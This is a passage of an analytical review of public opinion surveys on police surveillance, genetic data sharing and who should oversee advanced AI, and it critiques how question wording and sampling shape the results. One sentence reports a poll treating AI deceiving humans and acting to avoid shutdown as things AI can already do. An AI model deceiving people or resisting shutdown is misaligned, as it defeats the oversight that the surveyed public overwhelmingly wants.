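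Counting "sometimes" as acceptance also understates differences between uses. With those answers included, acceptance is 13 points higher for retrospective searches than for mobile checks. If only "always" and "usually" count, the gap is 31 points, and fewer than half the public accepts mobile checks. Unfamiliarity does not explain the low acceptance of mobile checks. While 34% had never heard of them, 28% had never heard of live cameras that look for vulnerable people, which were much more widely accepted.

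In the Home Office survey, 8% of respondents (306 people) said it was never acceptable to use live cameras to find suspects. When the survey then listed specific offences, 54% of this group accepted the cameras for murder and 52% for terrorism, while 30% still rejected them for every offence. People seem to think of ordinary policing when asked a general question, and to change their answer when they picture a murderer.

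The place matters as much as the offence. Live cameras were acceptable to 81% of respondents in airports, 61% in shopping centres and high streets, 44% in hospitals and 37% in residential streets. In areas with a lot of crime, 79% found the cameras always or usually acceptable, but only 36% did in areas with little crime. The Home Office reports the 36% figure as 80% because it also counts "sometimes". The actor and the technology are the same throughout, so general trust in the police cannot explain this variation. It fits contextual integrity better, although people may also be weighing how many criminals a camera would catch in each place.

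### Concern, support and the news

Polls with seemingly opposite headlines can describe the same public, because people can have concerns about facial recognition and still support police use of it. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), a local news report, describes polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias and privacy. In the Home Office survey, 89% of respondents ticked at least one concern, but 64% supported police use.

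The 2019 figures for the United States may be out of date. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reports that a majority of Americans oppose police use of Flock cameras, which read vehicle number plates. It found that 61% of respondents had heard about the cameras, after news stories about officers who misused them and about police who used them to search for women travelling for abortions. In 2019, 56% of Americans trusted the police with facial recognition. A number plate is less personal than a face, so one would expect police use of plate readers to be more popular, if anything.

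Another survey from the same month shows how much responses depend on the question. *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026), published by Police1, a news site for American police officers, reports that 54% of respondents opposed automated plate readers overall, yet nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. Many said that more safeguards would increase their support. People may be more accepting of whatever is already in place. If so, a survey taken before a technology arrives will tend to find more opposition than one taken afterwards.

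### Who may have people's genetic data

Surveys on medical and genetic data usually ask whether respondents would give their own data to a particular user, rather than whether they approve of what that user does to the public. *Global Public Perceptions of Genomic Data Sharing* (Middleton, Milne and colleagues, 2020) reports results from the largest of these surveys, "Your DNA, Your Say", in which 36,268 people in 22 countries and 15 languages said whether they would donate anonymous DNA and medical information to doctors, non-profit researchers and for-profit researchers.

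People were generally most willing to donate to doctors and least willing to donate to for-profit researchers, but most were either unwilling to donate to researchers or unsure about it. The gap between doctors and for-profit researchers was large in Poland, Portugal and Germany and smallest in Egypt, India and Pakistan. Middleton and colleagues suggest that the role of private companies in each country's healthcare may explain some of this variation, since many Indians, for example, prefer private hospitals to public ones.

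India, Pakistan and Egypt had the smallest gaps in trust between actors. Over half of respondents in India and Pakistan trusted more than one kind of user with their data, but fewer than 30% did in Egypt. A small gap can mean that people trust companies nearly as much as doctors, or that they trust nobody much, so the size of the gap does not show the level of trust.

People who trusted several users were more willing to donate in every country except India. Across all 22 countries, people who trusted at least two users had 3.85 times the odds of being willing to donate rather than unsure. If half of the less trusting group were willing, about 79% of the more trusting group would be. Here too, the direction of causation is unclear.

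The ranking changes in two national studies. *Sharing genomic data from clinical testing with researchers* (Vidgen, Kaladharan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,494 Australians about genetic data in Queensland's public health system records. *Public perceptions and attitudes of the national project of bio-big data* (Yang, Kim and Lee, 2023) surveyed 1,000 South Koreans aged 20 to 59 about a planned national database of health and genetic information. The table shows the share of respondents who would let each recipient have their data.

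| Recipient | Queensland study, anonymous data | Queensland study, identifiable data | South Korean study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 91.9% | 71.6% | 51.0% (government-funded institutes); 50.7% (private institutes such as university hospitals) |
| Non-profit organisations | 91.8% | 72.6% | 29.0% |
| The country's own government | 49.6% | 18.4% | 60.2% |
| Companies | 17.1% | 3.0% | 23.5% |

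Companies ranked last in both studies. Government bodies ranked first in South Korea, but in the Queensland study they ranked well behind domestic universities and slightly behind overseas ones (54.5%). When the data carried a name, willingness to share them with the Australian government fell by 31 points, and with universities by 20.

These surveys are weak evidence that Koreans trust their government and Australians do not. Vidgen and colleagues work at QIMR Berghofer, a medical research institute, and recruited respondents through its mailing list, magazine and social media pages. About 71% of respondents were 55 or older, against 37% of Australians, and 62% had been to university, against 23%. Nearly a third had worked in healthcare. People who subscribe to a research institute's magazine are unusually likely to want to help research institutes, so the sample probably inflates the figure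 at the top of the table.

The Korean study may lean the other way. It concerned a government project, and respondents read an introduction to the project from the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency, one of the bodies that run it. The survey took place in March 2021, when that agency was leading the response to Covid-19, and only 5.3% of the people invited completed it. The Korean questionnaire also gave patient advocacy groups as its example of a non-profit, whereas the Australian one asked about non-profit research organisations. Companies rank low despite all these differences, but the differences could explain much of government's position.

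A wider review, *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* (Cascini, Pantovic and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in 116 studies with 228,501 participants. People were more willing to share data for their own care than for other purposes, and their willingness also depended on the type of recipient. Overall willingness was much less consistent across studies, ranging from 10% to 98% for biobanks, which store samples and data for research.

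### Police searches of family-history databases

Christi Guerrini and colleagues surveyed 1,587 Americans in May 2018, a few weeks after the Golden State Killer arrest, and reported the results in *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* Of those surveyed, 79% supported police searches of websites that identify genetic relatives. Smaller majorities would let DNA testing companies disclose customer information to the police (62%) and let officers create fake profiles on genealogy sites (65%). Support was 80% when the purpose was to find violent criminals, 78% for crimes against children and 77% for missing persons, but only 39% for nonviolent crimes such as car theft or drug possession.

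Pew's random sample gives a lower figure. *About half of Americans are OK with DNA testing companies sharing user data with the police* (Perrin, 2020) reports that 48% of Americans found this acceptable in June 2019, while a third did not and 18% were unsure. Pew asked about companies sharing customers' data to help solve crimes in general, so the closest match is the 62%, not the 80%. Differences in the samples, the year between the surveys and Pew's large group of unsure respondents could all contribute to the 14-point gap.

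Guerrini and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid each person 25 cents. Their respondents were younger than Americans in general, 59% said that they or a relative had been the victim of a crime, and 24% had a law enforcement job in the family (a category that included security guards). Neither victimhood nor a police connection predicted support for the police once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, though both might be expected to raise it. Only sex predicted support, with women more supportive than men. Reweighting the sample to match the population on these traits would therefore change the results little, although the respondents may also have been unusual in unmeasured ways.

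Timing is the other likely source of bias. Most respondents will have heard of genetic genealogy, if at all, as the method that led to the Golden State Killer suspect. When a questionnaire or the news introduces a technique through such a case, people judge it by its best result and are less likely to think of its mistakes. Before the police found DeAngelo, they pursued an elderly man in an Oregon nursing home, whom they later cleared. Guerrini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tell respondents about such false leads. The bias may run the other way for license plate readers in the United States, since many people have heard of them through stories of police misuse. A researcher could measure the effect by telling half the respondents about the arrest and the other half about the man in the nursing home.

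Later studies also found more support for DNA database searches when the crime was serious. *Attitudes towards police use of consumer/private DNA databases in investigations* (2022) reports an international survey of 438 adults. Support was 83.5% for sexual assault, 83.2% for homicide and 85.2% for identifying human remains, but 62.8% for robbery and 58.9% for drug cases. People's moral outlook and attitudes to the police also affected how acceptable they found the searches.

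*Should the Police Use Genetic Genealogy Databases to Assist in Solving Crime?* (Marlor, Randall and Amankwaa, 2024) reports a survey of 373 university students in the UK, in which 76% supported searches about violent crime and 60% supported searches about nonviolent crime. In written comments, students asked for oversight and warrant requirements. The figures need some caution because the paper also reports 86% support among women and 75% among men for violent crime, which would give a total of 76% only if very few of the students were women.

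These samples are small and self-selected, so they can't be used to estimate how many Australians or Britons support the searches. In a general YouGov poll of British adults, described in Biometric Update's *Half of Brits OK with police using DNA supplied for ancestry analysis*, 55% supported police use of private ancestry databases. Still, all three studies found more support for searches in serious crime cases, though the gap varied widely: 41 points between violent and nonviolent crime for Guerrini and colleagues, about 25 points between sexual assault and drug cases in the international survey, and 16 points among the students. The police are the actor in every case, so these gaps are due to purpose alone, and they are at least as large as many of the gaps between actors.

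### Groups that the average hides

National trust can be high even when trust among a minority is much lower. In Pew's 2019 survey, about six in ten white Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 43% of Black Americans, a gap of 18 points. Black adults make up roughly 12% of American adults, so if their trust rose to match that of white adults, the national figure would rise by only about 2 points (0.12 × 18 ≈ 2.2). A change that small would barely show in a poll, even though it would reflect a large shift in the group with the most reason to worry about policing.

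Groups can also rank the actors differently. Among white adults, 27% distrusted the police with facial recognition, 55% distrusted technology companies and 73% distrusted advertisers. Among Black adults, the figures were 34%, 34% and 52%. The familiar finding that people distrust the police much less than technology companies largely reflects the views of the white majority. Black respondents were somewhat less likely to have heard of facial recognition, which may have lowered all three of their figures, but this would not explain why they distrusted the police and technology companies equally.

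Age divided Americans even more sharply. Among adults under 30, 42% found it acceptable for police to use facial recognition to assess public threats, compared with 76% of those aged 65 and over. The Home Office survey also found more support among people aged 55 and over and more opposition among those under 35. Unrepresentative samples are therefore a serious problem, because young internet users on a panel and people on a medical institute's mailing list will give different answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

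Pooling minority groups can also hide differences. Guerrini and colleagues found no effect of race on support for police DNA searches, but they compared white respondents with all others combined. YouGov's *What Americans think about home DNA tests* separates the groups and finds that 27% of Black Americans think the police should have no access to home DNA test data, against 19% of both white and Hispanic Americans. Black Americans were also more likely to refuse to share their own results to help convict a distant relative of a violent crime (32%, against 23% of white and 21% of Hispanic Americans). If Hispanic respondents resemble white ones, combining them with Black respondents will dilute the difference.

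Small samples cause similar problems in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had only 236 respondents from ethnic minorities, and 61% of them were comfortable with a police scenario, compared with 67% of the whole sample. The margin of error for a group that small is about 6 points, so the difference could be chance. The Home Office invited extra people to its survey and got 497 Asian and 207 Black respondents, enough to show differences between the two groups that a single figure for "ethnic minorities" would hide. Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police use in general, and also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about it. Asian respondents were more likely never to have heard of it, and more likely to say the police should never run retrospective searches. Both groups were more likely than white respondents to say they would avoid, or consider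 avoiding, an area with live cameras.

### Stable rankings, uncertain causes

The surveys are most convincing where they agree, because their faults differ. Commercial users came at or near the bottom among random samples, paid online panels and a medical institute's supporters, and the police did better than private companies in every country where researchers compared them on facial recognition. A single kind of sampling error is unlikely to produce that pattern. The percentages deserve much less confidence, because they shift by 20 points or more depending on the question's wording, the offence and the news.

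Most survey questions change the actor and the purpose together, so it is hard to tell why commercial users get less support. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 70% accepted police use of facial recognition to solve crimes, while 7% accepted supermarkets using it to study shoppers. Support also changed with the purpose when the actor stayed the same. It fell to 49% for day-to-day policing and rose to 17% for supermarkets checking the age of people buying alcohol. YouGov did not ask about supermarkets helping to catch a murderer or police studying shopping habits.

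Ritchie and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the actor from that of the purpose, because they asked about one purpose, tracking citizens, for the police, the government and private companies. Averaged over the three countries, 58% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly and 17.5% trusted companies, a gap of 41 points. When the purpose was to track citizens, 25% agreed with police use and 17% with company use, a gap of 8 points. Agreement with police use ranged from that 25% to 89% for finding people who had committed a crime. Taken at face value, these results mean that the purpose matters far more than the actor.

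This comparison between police and companies has two limits. Tracking citizens is so unpopular that support for companies could not fall much below support for the police. Respondents may also have imagined different purposes, such as police tracking suspects and companies tracking customers, even though the wording was the same. The effect of oversight is even harder to isolate because respondents make their own assumptions about it. Separating the effects of user, purpose and oversight takes an experiment, such as a 2026 choice experiment on genetic genealogy.

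## Surveys on who should run and oversee advanced AI

No institution has an established right to run advanced AI, so pollsters have to choose which possible operators and overseers to ask about. Their choices affect the answers.

### The RAND survey

RAND, an American policy research organisation, put the question most directly in a survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results, weighted to match the adult population on sex, age, race, education and household income.

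Respondents first rated how important it is for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. Forty-eight percent gave the top score of 10, and 78% gave at least 6. Respondents then said whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, choosing one answer from a randomly ordered list: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

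"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Multinational and public-private partnerships received more than half of the other answers, though not necessarily the support of half the public. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion or not wanting to give one. That is probably true of many, since there was no "don't know" option. But people who want nobody to operate such systems could also have chosen it, as could people who distrust every organisation on the list. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, one in five said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

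The bigger problem is that the question mixes up operating AI with overseeing it. The paper's heading is "Who should oversee advanced AI?", but respondents read "manage and operate". In most dangerous industries these are separate jobs. For example, a company runs a nuclear power station and a regulator inspects it, and many people would trust the company only because of the regulator. Someone who wanted that arrangement for AI could not choose it from RAND's list. The nearest option was a public-private partnership, which the paper describes as joint operation by companies, universities and public laboratories. Some support for partnerships may therefore come from people who wanted a check on whoever runs the system.

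RAND's researchers worded the question this way because they thought people would find it easier to say who should run a system than to judge designs for a regulator, and because they wanted to reflect proposals to let only vetted organisations operate the most capable models. However, the question did not mention vetting, so the answers do not show what people think of it.

An older survey of 2,000 Americans suggests that asking separately about building and managing AI would change the ranking. The survey, by the AI policy research centre GovAI (2019), found that Americans most trusted the US military and universities to build AI, but trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it. The military is part of the government, so the state ranked near the top or well down the list depending on the job and the branch.

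In Siegrist's account of gene technology, trust in the institutions that use a technology leads people to accept it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey in which people's trust in various actors to develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported developing it. Opinion may have changed since, because most people had not used a chatbot at the time.

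### Who prefers which kind of partnership

Sargent and colleagues also used multinomial logistic regression to estimate how personal characteristics and opinions affected the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above". This method gives a coefficient for each characteristic or opinion, holding the others constant. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change.

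People who rate monitoring AI as more important lean towards public and international bodies. The coefficient for the importance of monitoring was 0.208 for a multinational partnership, 0.111 for the US government and −0.097 for private firms. Compared with an otherwise identical person who rates monitoring at 5, someone who rates it at 10 has about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership (e to the power of 5 × 0.208), 1.7 times the odds of choosing the government and 0.6 times the odds of choosing private firms.

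People who want AI watched closely were about as likely as others to choose public-private partnerships (the coefficient was close to zero). Support for that option depended more on sex and income. Men had about 2.6 times the odds of women of choosing it, and people in households earning at least $100,000 had nearly three times the odds of those earning under $25,000. The paper groups public-private and multinational partnerships together as "collaborative" governance, which hides the fact that the multinational kind does attract people who want AI watched closely.

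### Low trust in government, but a preference for its authority

Most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies, and many doubt the companies' motives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults believed AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, so at least 49% must have believed they wanted both power and scientific and medical progress (78 + 71 − 100).

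Trust depends on how the question describes the companies. *Insights Report 2025* (2025), by Fathom, an American organisation that promotes new approaches to AI governance, found that 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI. A year later, 24% told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in AI company leaders. Respondents probably think of a few well-known executives when asked about "leaders of AI companies", whereas "technology companies" includes firms whose products they use every day. News about AI during that year may also have lowered trust.

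Government does no better on these questions. Fathom found that 35% trusted the federal government to govern AI. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of adults thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

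The results look very different when people have to choose between the government and AI companies. In June, the commercial polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when the two disagree over safety (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The government got 49% and the companies 16%, while 35% were not sure. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 62% preferred that the government set and check safety standards, and 24% preferred that companies set and check their own.

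Many Americans, then, would give the government the final say even though they doubt it will decide well. Someone can similarly accept a court's right to settle a dispute while expecting a bad judgment. A question about the final say concerns who has the right to decide, so it comes closer to measuring perceived legitimacy than the trust questions do. But people may also choose the government as the lesser of two evils. A choice between only two options can't distinguish these explanations, and 35% of respondents were unsure, so their answers don't help either.

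Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a particular Anthropic model was safe. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Among people who gave an opinion, the government's share was 68%, not far below its 75% on the general question.

Independent experts get more public support than either government or companies. They were the most trusted group in Fathom's survey, at 56%. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 89% of Verasight's respondents wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In Bryson Gillette's poll on who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national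 regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies.

These figures may overstate how much people would trust independent bodies in practice, because few exist yet. Respondents can imagine an ideal panel of scientists, but they judge the government and the companies on their records. A real oversight body would need someone to appoint and fund it, and people might then trust it less.

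Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI favored scientific bodies more, while the 15% who knew least ranked technology companies first. This is weaker evidence that informed people distrust the companies than it seems, because some of the link between knowledge and caution comes from how the firm measured knowledge. It asked what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. People who already worried about AI were more likely to get those items right.

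Quinnipiac also asked whether respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. That supports the idea that people care who uses AI, but the question did not distinguish between kinds of users. A respondent might have been thinking of a terrorist, a hostile army or the AI companies themselves, and each would call for a different restriction on access.

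### The institution or whoever runs it

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) can be used to test whether people trust the US government as an institution, regardless of who is president. Pew asked the same questions in 2024, under Joe Biden, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The table shows the percentage of adults with little or no confidence in each actor. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

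| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The US government to regulate AI effectively** | | | |
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| **US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | | |
| All adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Much of people's confidence in the government depends on who is in office. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of it than Democrats in 2024 and 13 points less doubtful in 2026. But even with their own party's president in office, 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government, so some of the doubt must concern the institution or the difficulty of regulating AI at all.

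Fox News polls covering a longer period show a similar pattern. In 2023, 39% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36% were in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share hardly changed, but the mix of voters in it probably did.

Views of the companies also moved along party lines in Pew's data, though less. Views of the technology itself did too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. The election did not transfer control of AI, so people seem to be adjusting their view of the whole subject to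 fit their view of the administration.

Republicans' support for Trump extends only partly to his handling of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters whose published results name no sponsor, found that 77% of Republicans approved of the job Trump was doing but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42% were unsure about his AI policy, which suggests that many had not heard enough to form a view.

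Public support for the government's right to set AI rules seems to depend less on who is president. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred standards led by the government. If that poll and Pew's reached comparable people, at least four in ten Democrats wanted the government to lead on AI safety while having little confidence in its ability to regulate AI. Democrats were less supportive when asked about something the current government was already doing. Only 56% of them supported existing arrangements for government experts to test models, compared with 65% of Republicans. With about 350 people in each party, chance could produce gaps of roughly this size, so the contrast is only a hint that Democrats accept the government's authority over AI more readily than they accept the officials now exercising it.

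Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June poll in which 52% of registered voters named big tech companies as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government. In 2019, 35% had named the companies and 58% the government. Trump was president both times, so a change of president cannot explain the shift. The 5-point lead for big tech in 2026 is small enough to be chance, but the 28-point shift in the margin since 2019 is too large for that. The question covers all of a technology company's activities, so the poll cannot show how much of the shift came from AI.

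### Foreign governments and international bodies

Americans want their country to lead in AI, though how strongly they appear to want it depends on the survey's response scale. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, including 37% who gave it a 10, and calls this a "resounding yes". In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, only 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. The results are compatible, because someone who thinks leadership is "somewhat important" might well score it 6 or 7.

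Concern about China seems to be more about the country than the technology. In RAND's data, people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but familiarity made no clear difference to how much they worried about China leading. Each extra point of concern about China on a 0 to 10 scale raised the odds of wanting the US government to operate advanced AI by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but had no significant effect on the odds of choosing multinational partnerships. People worried about China seem to care more that the operator is American than whether it is public or private.

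The AI Policy Institute asked voters which goal they prioritised more in AI policy, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Another 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. The first option combines two aims, and few people would say they want their enemies to have powerful AI. The two options are also compatible, since a company could innovate freely at home and still sell nothing to China. When the same poll asked a more concrete question and gave arguments on both sides, 64% favoured limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries.

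People trust other foreign actors much more than China to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, cites a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own government (43% and 44%), though many of them know little about the EU.

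A multinational partnership may have done well in the RAND survey partly because the survey did not mention any drawbacks. When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the objection that this could let foreign governments influence US companies, 55% were in favour and 26% against. The margin was much narrower when people had to weigh international coordination against American control. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks), while 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its own path.

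### How wording moves the numbers

Similar questions about the same institution can produce quite different figures. The *AI Index* also cites a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. Pew's figure from the same spring was 44%, but Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" rather than "responsibly" and recruited respondents differently, so the 13-point difference has no single clear cause.

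The AI Policy Institute's June poll is more useful for studying wording because the institute published the full text of all 35 questions. The table shows five of the poll's proposals.

| Proposal | Arguments respondents read | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | None | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | None | 82% | 8% | 10% |
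| Companies must test the most powerful systems before release | For and against | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Government experts test the most advanced models before release | For and against | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| The US works with other countries on shared safety standards | For and against | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Support was lower, and uncertainty higher, for the proposals that came with an objection. The 27-point gap between the off switch and government testing can't be attributed to the objection alone, because the proposals themselves differ, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch in principle. Respondents were also not told who would control the switch, and support would probably vary depending on whether it was a company, the president or an international agency.

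The poll presented both testing proposals with an argument for and against. Support was 12 points higher for legally requiring companies to test their own systems than for having government experts test them. People may prefer that the government make companies do the testing rather than do it itself. But the questions also differed in other ways, including the arguments they gave, so we cannot tell from this poll whether that preference explains the gap.

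The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban new data centres in their community, but only 38% chose the same ban when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. The difference was larger for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. With almost the same description of the ban each time, 63% of voters chose it over no regulation and 21% chose it over mandatory safeguards.

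Support for a ban depended on the alternative. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred safeguards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Quoting either the 63% or the 21% without the alternative would misrepresent whether Americans want a ban. Respondents also preferred safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, so the three comparisons give a consistent order of safeguards, a ban, then no regulation. That order is better evidence of what voters want than any single percentage, although the same people answered all three questions and may have tried to be consistent.

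Leaving out an "unsure" option can raise support too. When Verasight asked about publishing safety test results, 89% were in favour and 11% against, with nobody undecided. When it asked who should have the final say and let people answer that they were unsure, about a third did. Verasight also reported 80% support for letting the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk". That wording assumes the risk has already been established, but the government and the company would be arguing over whether the system poses one.

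### Pollsters with a stake in the answer

Several of these polls come from organisations that want a particular policy. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research but argues for mandatory safety rules. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Bryson Gillette poll, called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Fathom draws a recommendation from its findings, saying the public's trust in independent experts offers "a clear pathway forward". Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac do not campaign on AI, and RAND describes its work as nonpartisan analysis, although it makes policy recommendations.

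Campaigning organisations do not necessarily produce inflated figures. The AI Policy Institute found 65% support for a formal safety review of advanced models, below the 89% that Verasight found for independent review. The institute told people the case against a review and let them say they were unsure. Its interest as a campaigner shows more in what it emphasised. The 86% support for an off switch appears on the cover of its report, while the 59% for government testing first appears on page 7.

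Bogus positive answers are a separate problem because the institute drew its sample from opt-in online panels. It gave less weight to respondents who failed its attention checks, which should reduce the problem but will not remove it. Questions that ask people to agree with a statement, as the off-switch question did, are the most vulnerable.

Bryson Gillette's respondents read a description of each kind of AI before answering. For superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level systems within months or even weeks, and they read about the benefits that supporters expect. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Many people must have supported both, so the figures don't show how many would choose a pause over regulation.

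### Questions on which people have no settled view

Many people do not yet have an opinion about who should control advanced AI. The *AI Index* cites a survey of all 50 US states in which 41% expected federal regulation not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and over a third were unsure. In December 2025, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Fox News).

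Current polls show more clearly which arrangements people reject than which they would choose. Companies that answer only to themselves did badly whenever pollsters compared them with an outside authority, regardless of who paid for the poll. Respondents' choice of authority is much less settled and could be the federal government, a panel of experts or an international partnership, depending on the question. Most respondents have never seen any of these oversee an AI company. Real disputes, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, give people something more definite to judge, but also bring party loyalties into their answers.

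Experiments can show how far a preference depends on the details, and researchers have run them on AI regulation in seven countries. Pollsters could also ask about arrangements that already exist. The AI Policy Institute's June report mentions that Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a vetted group of partners, but the institute did not ask voters whether a company should be able to do that, or who should choose the partners.

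## Experiments that vary the user, the purpose and the safeguards

Most polls change the user and the purpose together, so they cannot show which one affected the answers. Vignette and choice experiments vary each detail at random, so researchers can measure the effects of the user and the purpose separately.

Suppose a scenario involves either the police or a supermarket, and either a search for a murderer or a study of shopping habits. A quarter of respondents read each of the four combinations. Say 80% accept the police searching for a murderer, 20% accept the police studying shoppers, 50% accept the supermarket searching for a murderer and 10% accept it studying shoppers. Averaged over both purposes, acceptance is 50% for the police and 30% for the supermarket, so the user makes a difference of 20 points. Averaged over both users, acceptance is 65% for the murder search and 15% for the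 shopping study, so the purpose makes a difference of 50 points. The comparison between users is fair because both averages contain the same mix of purposes.

Martin and Shilton collected 77,480 ratings of short scenarios from 1,915 people in their phone-app experiment. They prefer this method to direct questions because people tend to overstate their concern for privacy when asked about it outright, and find it hard to say which details matter most to them. Someone who rates 40 scenarios shows how much each detail matters to them without having to state it.

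### Who may use personal data

In an online experiment in Germany in mid-2022, researchers asked people how likely they would be to share health data in connection with cancer. They varied the type of data (readings from phone and watch sensors, medical records or blood samples), the recipient (a university research centre, a public health agency or a private company) and the purpose (a research programme to fight cancer, or personal advice on avoiding it). Each person rated three of the 18 possible scenarios from 1 (very unlikely to share) to 7 (very likely). Of the 1,161 people who finished, the researchers dropped 146 who had answered too fast to have read the text.

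The recipient and the type of data mattered about equally, and the purpose less than half as much. On a seven-point scale, willingness to share was 0.66 points lower for a company and 0.38 points lower for a public health agency than for a university. It was 0.62 points higher for blood samples than for sensor readings. Replacing the research programme with personal advice lowered it by 0.26 points. These shifts are modest, and even the least and most popular scenarios, which averaged 3.37 and 4.84, were fairly close to the midpoint.

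Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected blood samples to be the least popular type of data, because giving blood takes effort, and personal advice to be more popular than research, because it benefits the person who shares. The opposite was true in both cases. They had also expected people to prefer matching pairs, in which a company gives personal advice and a public body does research. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity also suggests that such pairings matter, since it judges combinations of details, but the researchers found no clear interaction. A company lost about as much support whatever the data and the purpose. The researchers suggest that all 18 scenarios may belong to the same healthcare setting and so share similar norms. About 1,000 respondents may also be too few to reveal small interactions.

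Every respondent read that the recipient guaranteed to keep the data safe, anonymous and protected from misuse, and that nobody's data would be transferred without consent. The company still scored lowest, so the promised safeguards did not close the gap between actors, although they may have narrowed it. Every scenario included the promise, so the experiment cannot measure its effect.

*Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) also varied the safeguards, in an experiment in Germany, Spain and the UK. The experiment had 1,682 respondents in December 2022 and 1,795 in May 2023, of whom 1,110 took part both times. They rated how appropriate it was to use health, location, household energy or social media data for public benefit. The recipient was a university researcher, a researcher at an internet company or a public agency. In each scenario, people either had to agree to the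 use (opt-in), could refuse it (opt-out), or could refuse it while an independent ethics committee also decided on each request. These combinations gave 33 scenarios, excluding public agencies using social media data.

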